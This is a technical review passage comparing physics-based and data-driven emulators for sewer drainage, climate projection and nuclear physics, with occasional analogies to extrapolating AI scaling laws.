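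| Catchment and emulator | Typical error (RMSE) | Largest error in a curve | Speed-up over SWMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wartegg, data-driven (NMF, 7 shapes) | 0.94 cm (4.1%) | 3.2 cm (7.7%) | 10,000 times |
| Wartegg, mechanistic | 4.4 cm (17.4%) | 22.6 cm (53.7%) | 100 times |
| Adliswil, data-driven (SVD, 6 shapes) | 3.19 l/s (2.6%) | 18.3 l/s (6.2%) | 50,000 times |
| Adliswil, mechanistic, constants from physical reasoning | 4.94 l/s (4.0%) | 23.2 l/s (7.9%) | 1,000 times |
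| Adliswil, mechanistic, constants fitted to runs | 3.42 l/s (2.8%) | 20.2 l/s (6.9%) | 1,000 times |

The errors are averages over the test runs. The root mean square error (RMSE) measures the typical error along a curve, and the largest error mostly reflects how well the emulator reproduces peaks.

At Wartegg, the mechanistic emulator's typical error was more than four times the data-driven emulator's. At Adliswil the gap was much smaller, and fitting the tank's constants closed nearly 90% of it. Most of the gap there came from the guess about how the release rate depends on slope, roughness and the other parameters. The tank itself contributed little, which is plausible because Adliswil's data cover only one rain event, whereas Wartegg's cover 900 storms chosen to be difficult.

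If a SWMM run takes three seconds, the controller needs more than eight hours to compare 10,000 possible actions with SWMM, five minutes with Wartegg's mechanistic emulator and three seconds with its data-driven one.

### Where the mechanism won

The mechanistic emulator did better on an artificial system that Carbajal and colleagues designed to show its strengths:

dx/dt = a(x₀) x + b(x₀)

The system is linear in time, but its two constants, a and b, depend nonlinearly on the starting value x₀. The emulators were trained on ten runs with six time points each and tested on the other 190 runs. In the plots, the mechanistic emulator reproduces the whole surface of outputs well, while the SVD emulator misses much of it, mainly because it draws straight lines between the six widely spaced time points. The paper gives no error figures for this test.

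The mechanistic emulator had a great advantage here because the team gave it the exact equation and functions a and b. Its prior mean was already the correct answer, like the true formula on the invented ladder. As expected, the test shows that correct equations can replace data, but it doesn't show how accurate the equations need to be.

A second artificial system partly addresses that. The team blended each curve with its neighbours, so the equation was only approximately right. With the original constants, the mechanistic emulator was biased wherever it had no data. Fitting the constants to the runs removed much of the bias, but the team rated the fitted emulator only equal to the SVD emulator.

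Carbajal and colleagues conclude that a mechanistic emulator is worth the extra effort when the training data are sparse or unevenly sampled. For example, some simulators change their time step during a run, so different runs report output at different times. A mechanistic emulator can use these runs directly, whereas matrix factorization requires putting them all on the same time grid first. If the only aim is a fast replacement for a simulator, they see no other advantage in using its equations.

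### How far the tests reached

The team split the runs randomly into training and test sets. A typical test storm at Wartegg had nearly two training storms among its eight immediate neighbours on the grid of intensities and durations, and no test storm was heavier than 100 mm per hour or longer than four hours. At Adliswil, 128 runs can surround only a small part of an eight-dimensional space, so many test points probably lay outside the region that the training runs enclosed. But each parameter stayed within its sampled range. The results therefore favour the data-driven emulator for prediction inside the range of the data. The team could have tested extrapolation by training both emulators on storms of up to 50 mm per hour and testing them at 100.

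The mechanistic emulator might not have won that test. Its equation describes how the water level changes over time during one storm. When the modeller fits the constants κ and c to each run, the equation doesn't determine how they change from one storm to a heavier one, so the modeller would have to estimate that relationship from the data and extrapolate it. Like the heaviness of the storm, the compute in a scaling ladder is a setting that differs between runs.

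For extrapolation in time, the case for mechanism is stronger. Carbajal and colleagues think that mechanistic emulation "might be favorable" there, although they measured no such forecast on either catchment. The data-driven emulator's shapes end at the last time point in the training data, so it has nothing to offer beyond it. The tank equation can keep running. We can work out its forecast for a single run that has been simulated up to some time, with no rain afterwards. The correction to the prior mean fades by a factor of e^(−κd) over a further time d, and the prior mean itself drains by the same factor, so the two combine into

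forecast = e^(−κd) × last known level

The emulator starts from the last level the simulator produced and lowers it at the tank's rate. This is far more sensible than drifting back to a constant if the real decline is exponential, but the decline at Wartegg is not. If the data ended just after the level dropped to its lower plateau, the linear reservoir would predict an immediate decline, whereas in the simulator the level stays constant for hours.

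People who build mechanistic emulators also try not to rely on extrapolation. Machac and colleagues (2018) used an emulator to calibrate the Adliswil model against a measured storm, which took about six days with SWMM itself. They spread their simulator runs over a region 1.05 times as wide as the parameter range they cared about, to keep the emulator accurate at the edges. They then added runs in the part of the range that best matched the measurements. With 128 runs, the results were good for two or four parameters and reasonable for eight.

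In the 2018 study, Machac and colleagues also checked the emulator's error bars, which Carbajal and colleagues did not do in their comparison. For each combination of parameter count and number of runs, they compared the error that the emulator predicted for itself with the error they measured. With two parameters and 128 runs, the predicted error was 5.83 and the measured error 0.85. Across all nine combinations, the predicted error was between two and nine times too large. The likely reason is the same one that widened the constant prior mean's intervals on the ladder. The team estimated the strength of the noise from the misfit between the tank and the simulator. Because the tank fits badly, the error bars stay wide even where nearby runs have corrected the prediction. Error bars that are too wide do less damage to a controller than ones that are too narrow, but they are a poor guide to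 the emulator's accuracy.

### Why earlier studies found a large gain

A year before Carbajal and colleagues' comparison, two studies reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. In *Emulation of dynamic simulators with application to hydrology*, Machac, Reichert and Albert (2016) emulated a simulator of water flowing along a channel. They compared a standard non-mechanistic emulator with versions whose priors came from increasingly detailed linear models. A single reservoir greatly improved accuracy. Adding a few more reservoirs made no significant difference, but replacing them with a linear model that was continuous along the channel improved accuracy by about as much again. In the second study, on the sewers of Adliswil, Machac and colleagues also found a significant gain from one reservoir and a considerable further gain from each of the next two refinements. The mechanistic emulator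 therefore needed fewer simulator runs to match the accuracy of a non-mechanistic one.

The main difference is the baseline against which the mechanistic emulator was compared. A standard GP emulator typically treats time as one more input and assumes little beyond smoothness. Even a crude tank model adds a lot of information to this, since it specifies that rain raises the water level and that the water then drains away. The SVD and NMF emulators learn this and more from the training curves. This would explain why the mechanistic emulator that improved on a standard GP at Adliswil later did worse than SVD on the same catchment.

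The number of simulator runs also matters. When Reichert and colleagues proposed the method, they were confident of an advantage only when there were few runs to learn from, and Machac and colleagues emphasize its accuracy with very few runs. Carbajal and colleagues had 128 runs of one catchment and 200 of the other. They point out that as the number of runs grows, the data override the prior, making any insight it contained unnecessary. They did not repeat the comparison with fewer runs, so we don't know how few it would have taken for the tank to do better. By 2018, Machac and colleagues accepted that a data-driven emulator could perform as well as theirs or better, depending on the simulator.

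All these priors were linear and SWMM is not, so neither set of results tells us much about what a better mechanism could do. Carbajal and colleagues suggest using the solution of a nonlinear equation as the prior mean, which they expect would improve extrapolation and reduce the number of runs needed. The error bars would still come from the linear equation's kernel. Another option is to use data to correct the linear theory. *A dynamic emulator for physically based flow simulators under varying rainfall* starts from a classic linear method in hydrology, which assumes that twice the rain produces twice the flow and that the effects of successive showers add up. The emulator then learns a correction for the errors these assumptions cause and can predict the response to new rainfall series.

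Newer flood emulators avoid the restriction to linear equations by using neural networks. *Toward AI-Driven Digital Twins for Metropolitan Floods* (2026) describes one whose steps imitate water flowing from wet cells of a map to dry ones. It predicted floods from dike breaches on artificial landscapes absent from its training data. But the same survey also describes a network without such flow rules that predicted flood depths in the Danish city of Odense for new locations and new rain events. New terrain and new storms can still resemble those in the training data, so neither result shows which kind of emulator would do better on a flood larger than any in its training data.

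## Climate projections: the physical prior wins outside the range

The drainage comparison used test storms within the range of the training storms, and the data-driven emulator performed better. Climate scientists often have to predict outside the range of their data, because many of the futures they study contain more greenhouse gas than any year on record. Bouabid and colleagues compared three emulators on such futures: a simple physical climate model called FaIR, a GP with no physics, and FaIRGP, a GP with FaIR as its prior mean.

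### From emissions to temperature

FaIR converts emissions into atmospheric concentrations, concentrations into radiative forcing, and forcing into global surface temperature. Radiative forcing is the change in energy flow at the top of the atmosphere due to human or natural causes, measured in watts per square metre (W/m²).

The last step is an energy balance model whose boxes form a stack, such as the land and air, the shallow ocean and the deep ocean. Forcing heats only the top box, and heat then passes between neighbouring boxes. A change of variables separates the equations, so that each can be solved on its own:

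dSᵢ/dt = (qᵢF(t) − Sᵢ) / dᵢ

T(t) = S₁(t) + S₂(t) + …

F is the forcing, T is the warming since pre-industrial times, and each Sᵢ is one component of that warming. Each component has a response time dᵢ and eventually reaches a warming of qᵢ per W/m² of constant forcing. It behaves like the tank in the drainage emulators, with forcing in place of rain and 1/dᵢ as the release rate.

FaIR is a mechanistic model, but its step from concentrations to forcing has a weaker foundation. For each gas, it calculates forcing as the sum of a logarithmic, a linear and a square-root term in the concentration, with fitted coefficients. Bouabid and colleagues regard this formula as mainly empirical and note that the coefficients vary substantially with the data and the fitting method.

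### A Gaussian process for the forcing

The team placed the GP on the forcing because it is the least certain step. The GP's prior mean is FaIR's forcing, and its Matérn 3/2 kernel compares emissions instead of dates. It uses the running total for carbon dioxide, which stays in the air for a long time, and the current year's emissions for methane, sulphur dioxide and black carbon. If FaIR's forcing is too low in 2090 on one emissions path, the emulator can apply a similar correction in 2060 on another path that has reached similar emissions by then.

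The temperature equations are linear, so a GP for the forcing produces a GP for the temperature. Its prior mean is FaIR's temperature projection:

m(t) = Σᵢ (qᵢ/dᵢ) ∫₀ᵗ F(s) e^(−(t−s)/dᵢ) ds

The kernel applies the same weighting to both of the years it compares:

k(t, t′) = Σᵢ Σⱼ (qᵢqⱼ / dᵢdⱼ) ∫₀ᵗ ∫₀ᵗ′ K(s, s′) e^(−(t−s)/dᵢ) e^(−(t′−s′)/dⱼ) ds′ ds

Here K is the kernel of the forcing. Two years have strongly correlated temperatures if the emissions leading up to them were similar, and the response times determine how far back emissions matter. After a decade, a brief pulse of forcing keeps 29% of its effect if the response time is 8 years and 88% if it is 80 years. Natural year-to-year variation enters as white noise on the top box, which adds an exponential kernel as it did for the tank.

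One drawback of this design is that the emulator attributes every misfit in temperature to the forcing, even if the error comes from FaIR's ocean model. The team warns that errors may compensate for one another. When they compared the inferred historical forcing with the simulator's, the typical error was 0.484 W/m², only slightly below FaIR's 0.496, and before 1950 it was larger than FaIR's.

### Leaving out one scenario

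The data came from ClimateBench, a public benchmark for climate emulators, and the simulator was the Norwegian Earth System Model (NorESM2). The team used one run covering 1850 to 2014 and four runs of possible futures up to 2100. The last two digits of each future's name give its approximate forcing in 2100, so SSP245 reaches about 4.5 W/m².

Bouabid and colleagues trained the emulators on historical data and three of the four future scenarios, then tested them on the fourth. The plain GP had a prior mean of zero and the same Matérn kernel that FaIRGP uses for the forcing. FaIR ran with fixed parameters from an earlier calibration to NorESM2. The errors below are root mean square errors (RMSE) in °C for 2015–2100.

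| Test scenario | FaIR | Plain GP | FaIRGP | Coverage of 95% intervals, plain GP | Coverage, FaIRGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSP126 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 100% | 97% |
| SSP245 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 100% | 100% |
| SSP370 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 100% | 94% |
| SSP585 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 100% | 88% |

SSP245 lies between the other scenarios, so predicting it is interpolation. The plain GP did as well as FaIRGP on SSP245 and had about a third less error than FaIR. ClimateBench uses SSP245 as its test scenario, so a high benchmark score is evidence of little beyond good interpolation.

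On SSP585, the most extreme scenario, FaIRGP had clearly the smallest error, but the plain GP was only slightly worse than FaIR. This is a fairly easy test of extrapolation, because the training data included a forcing of about 7.0 W/m², from SSP370, and the target was 8.5. The plain GP goes wrong towards the end of the century, but the score averages over 86 years, and for much of that time SSP585 is still within the range of the other scenarios.

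A second comparison covered temperature maps for 2080 to 2100 only. The team produced maps from FaIR using pattern scaling, which makes the warming at each place a fixed multiple of global warming plus a constant. Averaged over the four test scenarios, the error was 1.07°C for the plain GP, 0.64°C for FaIR with pattern scaling and 0.62°C for FaIRGP. FaIRGP's advantage over FaIR had almost disappeared. Its correction helps most in the first few decades, and its forecast returns to FaIR's far from the training data.

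The plain GP's intervals always contained the true values, which means they were too wide. FaIRGP's intervals contained 95% of the true values on average, but only 88% on SSP585, where they missed about ten of 86 years and the projections were too cool late in the century. Misses tend to cluster in neighbouring years, so we can't estimate precisely from one run how far the coverage falls short.

A new combination of inputs can also take an emulator outside its training range. Bouabid and colleagues tested emulators on a NorESM2 run with historical aerosol emissions but no emissions of long-lived greenhouse gases, whereas every training run had included both. In four industrial regions, the plain GP's error was roughly twice that of FaIR with pattern scaling. FaIRGP's error was 9% to 38% lower than that of FaIR with pattern scaling, so the physical prior and the data both helped.

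### Training on the past alone

A harder test used only the historical run for training and all four future scenarios for testing. The errors were 0.208°C for FaIR, 1.875°C for the plain GP and 0.191°C for FaIRGP.

The plain GP returned to its prior mean of zero almost as soon as the data ended, so it predicted that the climate would go back to its pre-industrial temperature. Its average absolute error, 1.69°C, equalled its average shortfall, so it was too cold in practically every year. Its 95% intervals contained 0.9% of the true values (about three of the 344 simulated years), while FaIRGP's contained 94.8%. The same kind of emulator had covered 100% of the true values in the leave-one-out test. Maximum likelihood had probably set the width of the plain GP's prior from a period with little warming, so the error bars were still narrow when the temperature left the range of that period.

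A GP with a zero prior mean is a weak baseline, though. Warming is nearly proportional to cumulative carbon dioxide emissions. *FaIRv2.0.0* (Leach, Jenkins and colleagues, 2021) estimates about 1.5°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, with the rate falling by around 15% for each further 1,000 billion tonnes. A straight line in cumulative emissions would probably have come much closer than this GP, without any energy balance equations.

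*The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators* (2024) reports that a linear regression also did well on ClimateBench, beating ClimaX, a neural network with 100 million parameters, on three of four variables, including temperature. This was partly because deep learning emulators can fit the natural variability of individual runs. With 50 simulations per emissions path instead of 3, the linear method was still better on temperature, but a deep learning method could beat it on precipitation. The historical test therefore shows that a constant is a terrible prior mean for a warming climate, but not that every statistical extrapolation would have failed. An empirical formula that happened to have the right shape might have done nearly as well as the physics.

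It also provides little evidence about the benefit of adding a GP to FaIR, which reduced FaIR's error by only 8%. FaIR alone accounts for 99% of the improvement over the plain GP, so the result depends on where FaIR's parameters came from.

### How the prior was calibrated

A footnote in the FaIRGP paper says that FaIR's parameters were an exception to the historical-only training, because they were calibrated on NorESM2's output for future scenarios. Leach and colleagues, who carried out the calibration, give a slightly different account. For each climate model, they fitted the temperature response to two idealized experiments, one in which carbon dioxide quadruples overnight and one in which it rises by 1% a year, quadrupling after 140 years. They also used the 1% runs for the carbon cycle, but only from year 60 onwards, because FaIR's equations could not fully reproduce the early years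 and they prioritized long-term behaviour.

Neither experiment is one of the four test scenarios, but both reach the same range of forcing. Each doubling of carbon dioxide adds about 3.7 W/m², so quadrupling it adds about 7.4. Human-caused forcing in 2019 was about 2.9 W/m², according to Leach and colleagues. The GP in the historical test was therefore trained on forcing of up to roughly 3 W/m², while its prior mean came from runs of the same simulator at more than 7 W/m², compared with 8.5 in SSP585. A later release, *FaIR calibration data*, likewise bases the climate response on 49 experiments with suddenly quadrupled carbon dioxide.

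This is sensible for climate emulation, because two idealized runs are enough to calibrate an emulator that can then predict the response to any number of emissions paths. But the historical test does not show that physical equations and past data are enough to predict an unprecedented future, because FaIR's equations supplied the shape of the response, while its size and speed came from runs near the target.

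Someone forecasting an AI model that nobody has trained yet has no runs at the target size to calibrate on. Simulating a year of climate takes no more compute with four times the pre-industrial carbon dioxide than with the pre-industrial amount, but in AI the input being extrapolated is compute itself, so a more extreme input requires more of it. The nearest substitute for a run at the target size is a large model trained earlier with a different recipe. Using that model is like calibrating FaIR on one climate model and using it to predict another.

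Leach and colleagues also did something closer to the AI forecaster's task. They sampled a million sets of FaIR parameters and weighted each by how well it reproduced the present level and rate of human-caused warming. This narrowed the 5–95% range for the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide from 1.8–8.1°C to 1.9–6.6°C. The range for warming at the moment of doubling, when carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year, narrowed proportionally more, from 1.1–3.0°C to 1.3–2.4°C. Even the initial ranges for these quantities relied on the idealized experiments. Past warming constrains the fast part of the response more than the slow part, which has hardly begun. The irreducible error in a scaling law is hard to estimate from small models for a similar reason.

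### Uncertainty in the physical model

FaIRGP, as tested, holds FaIR's parameters fixed, so its error bars omit uncertainty about them. To find out how much this matters, Bouabid and colleagues drew 1,000 versions of FaIR, all roughly consistent with present-day warming, and built a FaIRGP on each. They then split the total variance into the spread among the 1,000 mean predictions, which represented uncertainty about FaIR, and the average variance within the FaIRGPs, which represented everything else, including natural variability.

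In the projections for 2100, uncertainty about FaIR dominated under SSP126 and SSP585, the two scenarios outside the range of the training data. Under SSP245 and SSP370, FaIRGP's own uncertainty was still a significant share of the total. The training runs bring forecasts based on different versions of FaIR closer together within that range, but they don't correct FaIR's errors outside it.

The comparison may exaggerate FaIR's share, because the 1,000 versions reflect differences between many climate models, whereas the GP was trained on only one. Even so, it suggests that coverage on SSP585 was 88% because the intervals left out a source of error that matters more as predictions move further from the training data. A GP built around a scaling law would have the same weakness if the developer fixed the law's constants at their best estimates.

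### What later emulators add

*A theoretical framework to understand sources of error in Earth System Model emulation* (Womack, Flierl and colleagues, 2026) partly supports the case for physical structure. The study used toy climate models to train six kinds of emulator on one forcing scenario at a time and test them on three others. Response functions, which like FaIR calculate temperature from the whole history of forcing, generally had the smallest errors. Pattern scaling, which ignores that history, had the largest error in three of the four experiments. However, the toy climates in those three experiments were linear, so the response functions already had the correct form.

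The same study found that emulators extrapolated worst after training on steadily accelerating emissions. FaIR's equation shows why. If forcing grows exponentially, in proportion to e^(t/τ), each component of the warming soon settles at

Sᵢ = F qᵢ / (1 + dᵢ/τ)

Total warming is then a fixed multiple of the forcing, and the data determine only that multiple, not the separate values of qᵢ and dᵢ. Suppose τ is 50 years. A climate with one component, a response time of 50 years and q = 1 warms by 0.5°C per W/m², and so does a climate that responds at once with q = 0.5. While emissions accelerate, an emulator can't distinguish the two. If the forcing then stops rising, the second climate stops warming immediately, while the first keeps warming until its total warming is twice that of the second.

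A scaling ladder can have a similar limitation. If model size and training data always grow in the same proportion, the terms A/N^α and B/D^β shrink together and are hard to estimate separately. The fitted law may be accurate for models with that ratio of data to parameters but fail for a model trained with a different one.

One remedy is to choose more informative training runs. In *Optimal scenario design for climate emulation*, Womack, Bouabid and colleagues (2026) used a simple climate model based on FaIR to design emissions paths from which a neural network could learn as much as possible. The resulting paths are useless as policy forecasts; one swings between removing 46 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and emitting 146 billion. When the team ran two such paths through a more detailed model, an emulator trained on them had 33% less error on a set of unseen policy scenarios than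 one trained on six standard paths, although the latter was still better on its own training scenarios. This approach uses physics to choose the training runs instead of building it into the emulator's prior. It still relies on information about the target range, because the design process targeted a set of scenarios that included sudden, extreme forcing.

Some learned emulators appear to extrapolate well without an energy balance model. *Emulating the Forced Response of Climate Models with Generative Machine Learning* (2026) reports that its emulator, ArchesClimate-SSP, stayed physically consistent with the simulator on unseen scenarios, including strong extrapolations. It was validated against MESMER-M, a statistical emulator of land temperature, so we can't tell whether a physical model would have done better. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*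 (2026) tested a learned ocean emulator on the different orbital conditions of the distant past. The emulator adjusted appropriately to the new forcing and beat two baselines that mapped the forcing directly to the state of the ocean.

These findings conflict with the view that data-driven emulators can only interpolate, but less so with the FaIRGP results. The plain GP had to learn to map emissions directly to temperature from a few hundred yearly values. The ocean emulator learned how one state of the ocean leads to the next, which may carry over better to new conditions. None of these studies repeats the comparison of a physical model, a learned model and a combination of the two under the same stronger forcing. There is therefore good evidence that a physical prior improves extrapolation for global temperature, but little evidence for anything more detailed.

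Some newer emulators split the work between a physical model and a learned one. In *GCMagicc v1* (2026), MAGICC, an energy balance model with a 50-layer ocean, calculates global temperature and heat uptake, and a generative model produces the detailed climate consistent with them. A correction then keeps the generated global temperature in line with MAGICC's. *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026) also recommends using energy balance theory to constrain data-driven models during training. It describes climate projections as predictions outside the training distribution, with no clear benchmark of success on a useful timescale. AI developers, by contrast, can check a forecast as soon as the large model finishes training.

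## Nuclear physics: correcting a theory and projecting its equations

Nuclear physicists use GPs to correct their theories, much as FaIRGP corrects FaIR, and can check the results against later measurements. They also use eigenvector continuation, which solves a much smaller version of the theory's equation at the target instead of learning a correction. It extrapolates far better than a plain GP but requires much more knowledge of the system.

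### Twelve theories and 55 new measurements

As an atomic nucleus gains neutrons, the last ones generally become easier to remove, until at the neutron dripline it can't hold any more. Physicists track this with the two-neutron separation energy, which is the energy needed to remove two neutrons, in MeV (millions of electronvolts). It falls to zero at the dripline. Some of the neutron-rich nuclei that matter for the origin of the elements are too short-lived for current experiments, so physicists have to calculate their separation energies from theory.

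*Bayesian approach to model-based extrapolation of nuclear observables* (Neufcourt, Cao and colleagues, 2018) uses twelve theories that predict this energy. Ten use density functional theory, which calculates the properties of a nucleus from the densities of its protons and neutrons, with constants fitted to measured nuclei. The other two, FRDM-2012 and HFB-24, depend more on terms adjusted to fit the data.

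For each theory, the team subtracted the theory's values from the measured values and trained a GP on these residuals. The GP had a prior mean of zero and a squared-exponential kernel, which encodes the assumption that nuclei with similar numbers of protons and neutrons have similar residuals. The corrected forecast is the theory's value plus the predicted residual. This is a discrepancy model in which the theory's constants stay fixed. The team also trained a Bayesian neural network, which gives error bars because it has a probability distribution over its weights.

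The training data were 537 separation energies known by 2003, and the test data were 55 added to the standard tables by 2016. Splitting the data by date makes the test an extrapolation, because the later measurements are mostly of more exotic nuclei. Several earlier studies had tested neural networks on nuclei picked at random from the known region. Neufcourt and colleagues think this is a major reason those studies reported larger improvements than their own basic network achieved.

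The table gives root mean square errors on the new measurements, in MeV, for nuclei with at least 20 protons.

| Theory | Uncorrected | With GP | With neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkM* | 1.01 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| SLy4 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| UNEDF1 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| DD-PC1 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| FRDM-2012 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| HFB-24 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Average of all twelve | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.51 |

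The GP reduced the average error by 38%, and it helped most where the theory was worst. With lighter nuclei included in both training and testing, the reduction was only 20%.

The neural network needed extra inputs to get this close. In the table, both methods also received each nucleus's distance from the "magic" numbers of protons and neutrons, which make nuclei unusually stable. Without these inputs, the network reduced the average error by 7% instead of 28%. The GP did equally well without them because it could already learn the pattern around the magic numbers from neighbouring nuclei.

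The study measures how much the data improve a theory. It doesn't include a GP trained directly on the separation energies, without a theory, so we can't tell how much starting from a theory improves the predictions.

### Coverage and stability

For most of the theories whose coverage the team plotted, the GP's error bars contained about the right share of the new measurements, or slightly more. The exception was HFB-24. Its developers had fitted it so closely to known nuclei that the residuals were tiny, which made the GP's error bars too narrow, as with the power law on the invented ladder. They had even used some of the 55 test measurements in the fit, which gave HFB-24 an unfair advantage.

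The GP was also more stable than the neural network. It had three parameters to estimate from about 500 data points, whereas the network had 121, or 181 with the extra inputs. The team estimated both models' parameters by random sampling, and the network's forecasts far from the data still varied between runs after as many as ten million samples.

A further test used four separation energies that a laboratory in Finland had just measured. The GP reduced the error for eleven of the twelve theories and left the twelfth almost unchanged. The neural network increased the error for five theories, and tripled it for UNEDF0, from 0.11 to 0.33 MeV. Four measurements from one small region are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the network's instability.

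### How far the correction reaches

The GP's correction fades quickly beyond the measured nuclei. For DD-PC1, about 90% of the correlation lies within four protons and two neutrons of a given nucleus.

In tin, for example, measured separation energies stop short of 86 neutrons, and DD-PC1 puts the dripline at 126. The GP's correction leaves the central forecast at 126, while the neural network's moves it to 118. The network's correction persists that far from the data because each of its units uses an S-shaped function that levels off at a nonzero value. Nobody knows which forecast is better because there are no measurements at those neutron numbers.

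Taking the GP's error bars into account, Neufcourt and colleagues give 118 neutrons as a cautious lower limit for the dripline, at the 95% level. But because the kernel is stationary, the error bars level off far from the training data, however wrong the theory becomes there. For DD-PC1, they level off at a standard deviation of about 0.87 MeV. Coverage was good on the 55 test nuclei, but the team acknowledges that these were relatively close to the training data, so it doesn't show whether the error bars are wide enough farther out.

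### Choosing a theory by its fit

Neufcourt and colleagues cite a 2014 assessment by Sobiczewski and Litvinov, who found no correlation between how well a theory fitted known nuclear masses and how well it predicted new ones. If this holds generally, the usual practice of choosing between formulas by their fit to the available data is little help in extrapolation.

On the 55 new measurements, theories that fit known masses more closely did not always predict better. FRDM-2012 and HFB-24 fit known masses to within about 0.6 MeV, much better than the other ten theories, and their uncorrected forecasts were among the best. But SLy4 predicted the new separation energies better than DD-PC1, even though it misses known masses by about 5 MeV and DD-PC1 by only 2 to 3. This is partly because a separation energy is a difference between two masses, so an error shared by both cancels out. After the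 GP's correction, FRDM-2012 and HFB-24 no longer had an advantage. Their errors were 0.36 and 0.40 MeV, compared with 0.33 and 0.34 for the density functional theories SV-min and UNEDF0.

The team left out mass formulas with many parameters fitted directly to the data, arguing that such formulas can't be expected to extrapolate well. This is plausible, but the study did not test it. The scaling laws that AI developers use are also empirical formulas, although they have far fewer parameters.

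### Solving a small version of the equation

Eigenvector continuation addresses a different problem, in which physicists have an equation they are willing to treat as exact, but solving it takes too long. The energies a nucleus can have are the eigenvalues of a large matrix, the Hamiltonian. The lowest eigenvalue is the ground-state energy, and its eigenvector describes the internal state of the nucleus at that energy. The matrix depends on constants called couplings, which set the strengths of the forces between protons and neutrons. To fit the couplings to experiments, physicists need to compute the energy at a great many coupling values.

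The method solves the full equation at a few training points and stores the eigenvectors. As the couplings change, the eigenvector changes smoothly and tends to stay close to the space spanned by a few examples. At a new point, the emulator therefore minimizes the energy over linear combinations of the stored eigenvectors.

A small invented example shows the steps. Let the Hamiltonian H(c) be a 3-by-3 matrix with the rows (−1, −c, 0), (−c, 0, −c) and (0, −c, 1), where c is a single coupling. Its lowest eigenvalue is −√(1 + 2c²), but suppose we have only enough compute to find it and its eigenvector at c = 0 and c = 2. The eigenvalues there are −1 and −3, and the eigenvectors, ignoring their lengths, are v₁ = (1, 0, 0) and v₂ = (2, 2, 1).

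To predict the energy at c = 12, we need two small matrices, given here in the form used by *Eigenvector continuation for the pairing Hamiltonian* (2023):

Hᵢⱼ = vᵢ · H(12) vⱼ

Nᵢⱼ = vᵢ · vⱼ

The first has the rows (−1, −26) and (−26, −147) and expresses the Hamiltonian at c = 12 in terms of the two vectors. The second has the rows (1, 2) and (2, 9) and accounts for their lengths and overlap. The possible energies E are those for which the determinant of H − EN, built from these small matrices, is zero. This gives

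5E² + 52E − 529 = 0

The lower solution is −16.73, within 2% of the true energy of −17, although the target is six times the largest training value. A straight line through the two known energies would give −13, and a GP with their average as its prior mean would revert towards −2.

The prediction is good because the calculation uses the matrix at c = 12 directly. The training runs supply only the vectors to mix, so the calculation needs no assumption about how the energy changes with c. Any error also makes the predicted energy too high, because no mixture can have an energy below the true minimum.

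The method fails if the new eigenvector lies far from the space of mixtures. At c = −2 the true energy is −3, but the same two vectors give −1.87. In every mixture of v₁ and v₂ the second entry is twice the third, but in the true eigenvector, (2, −2, 1), it is −2 times the third. The target c = −2 is closer to the training points than c = 12 is, so distance from the data is not a reliable guide to the error.

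### Tests on helium-4

In *Eigenvector Continuation as an Efficient and Accurate Emulator for Uncertainty Quantification*, König, Ekström and colleagues (2019) tried the method on helium-4, which has two protons and two neutrons. Their Hamiltonian was a 2,775-by-2,775 matrix with 16 couplings. They compared eigenvector continuation to polynomial interpolation and a GP with a squared-exponential kernel.

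One test varied three couplings and used 12 training points. The errors of eigenvector continuation were too small to see in the plots, both inside and outside the region enclosed by the training points. The GP and the polynomial performed poorly even inside it. Another test varied all 16 couplings and used 64 training points. Eigenvector continuation remained accurate, while the GP and the polynomial failed completely, even though every test point required only interpolation.

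The extrapolation in the three-coupling test was modest. All training and test points had couplings between −2 and 2, so the test points outside the enclosed region were mostly near the corners of the same box. For 16 couplings, König and colleagues showed no extrapolation of the energy. That test was also hard for the GP, which had only four training points per coupling and no information about the Hamiltonian. Still, eigenvector continuation reached errors below 1% with the same 64 training points.

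Theory suggests why eigenvector continuation needs so few training points. Cook (2026) writes in the doctoral thesis *Parametric Matrix Models for Emulation in Nuclear and Many-Body Physics* that the error of a GP's mean prediction falls as a power of n, the number of training points, with an exponent between −1/2 and −1. The error of eigenvector continuation eventually falls exponentially in n^(1/d), where d is the number of parameters, so the method's advantage over a GP is greatest when d is small.

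Eigenvector continuation takes more computation to run than a GP because each prediction requires solving a small eigenvalue problem. For helium-4 it was at most 614 times faster than the full calculation, though the speedup grows for heavier nuclei. The method also has no built-in error bars. König and colleagues estimated them for the squared radius of helium-4 by repeating the calculation with 32 other training sets of 128 points each. The spread of the results matched the actual errors well. This requires many extra training runs, and the spread could miss an error that all the training sets share.

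### The same data with and without the equation

One of Cook's examples comes closer to isolating the effect of the equation than the helium-4 comparison, which changes the whole method at once. In this example, heat or some other quantity spreads along a line at a rate set by a constant, the diffusivity. Cook simulated this at 1,000 positions for five diffusivities between 0.1 and 5, then used the results to predict what happens at a diffusivity of 10.

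Two emulators were trained on these simulations, and each reduced the 1,000 variables to 10. One projected the known diffusion equation onto the ten most important patterns in the data, much as eigenvector continuation projects a Hamiltonian. Its prediction was within 1% of the exact solution, except where the solution was almost zero. The other, dynamic mode decomposition, estimated from the data alone how the solution changes from one moment to the next. It interpolated well between the five diffusivities but did poorly at a diffusivity of 10, especially at late times.

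Cook had already chosen the most accurate of several ways to make the data-driven emulator depend on the diffusivity, and thinks more tuning could improve it. But the data contain no direct information about how the patterns change beyond a diffusivity of 5. The projected emulator can use any diffusivity, because the diffusivity just multiplies one term in the equation.

This result is stronger than FaIRGP's because the equation alone was enough to get from 5 to 10, with no calibration run near the target. But it is also weaker, because the same equation had generated the test data, whereas FaIR only approximates its simulator.

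### What each method requires

To correct an approximate theory's residuals with a GP, a modeller needs only the theory's outputs and some measurements, so the theory can be a black box. For eigenvector continuation, the modeller must be able to write down the equation itself at the target and must have the complete internal state at each training point. The review *Eigenvector Continuation and Projection-Based Emulators* (2023) calls such methods model-driven and GPs data-driven.

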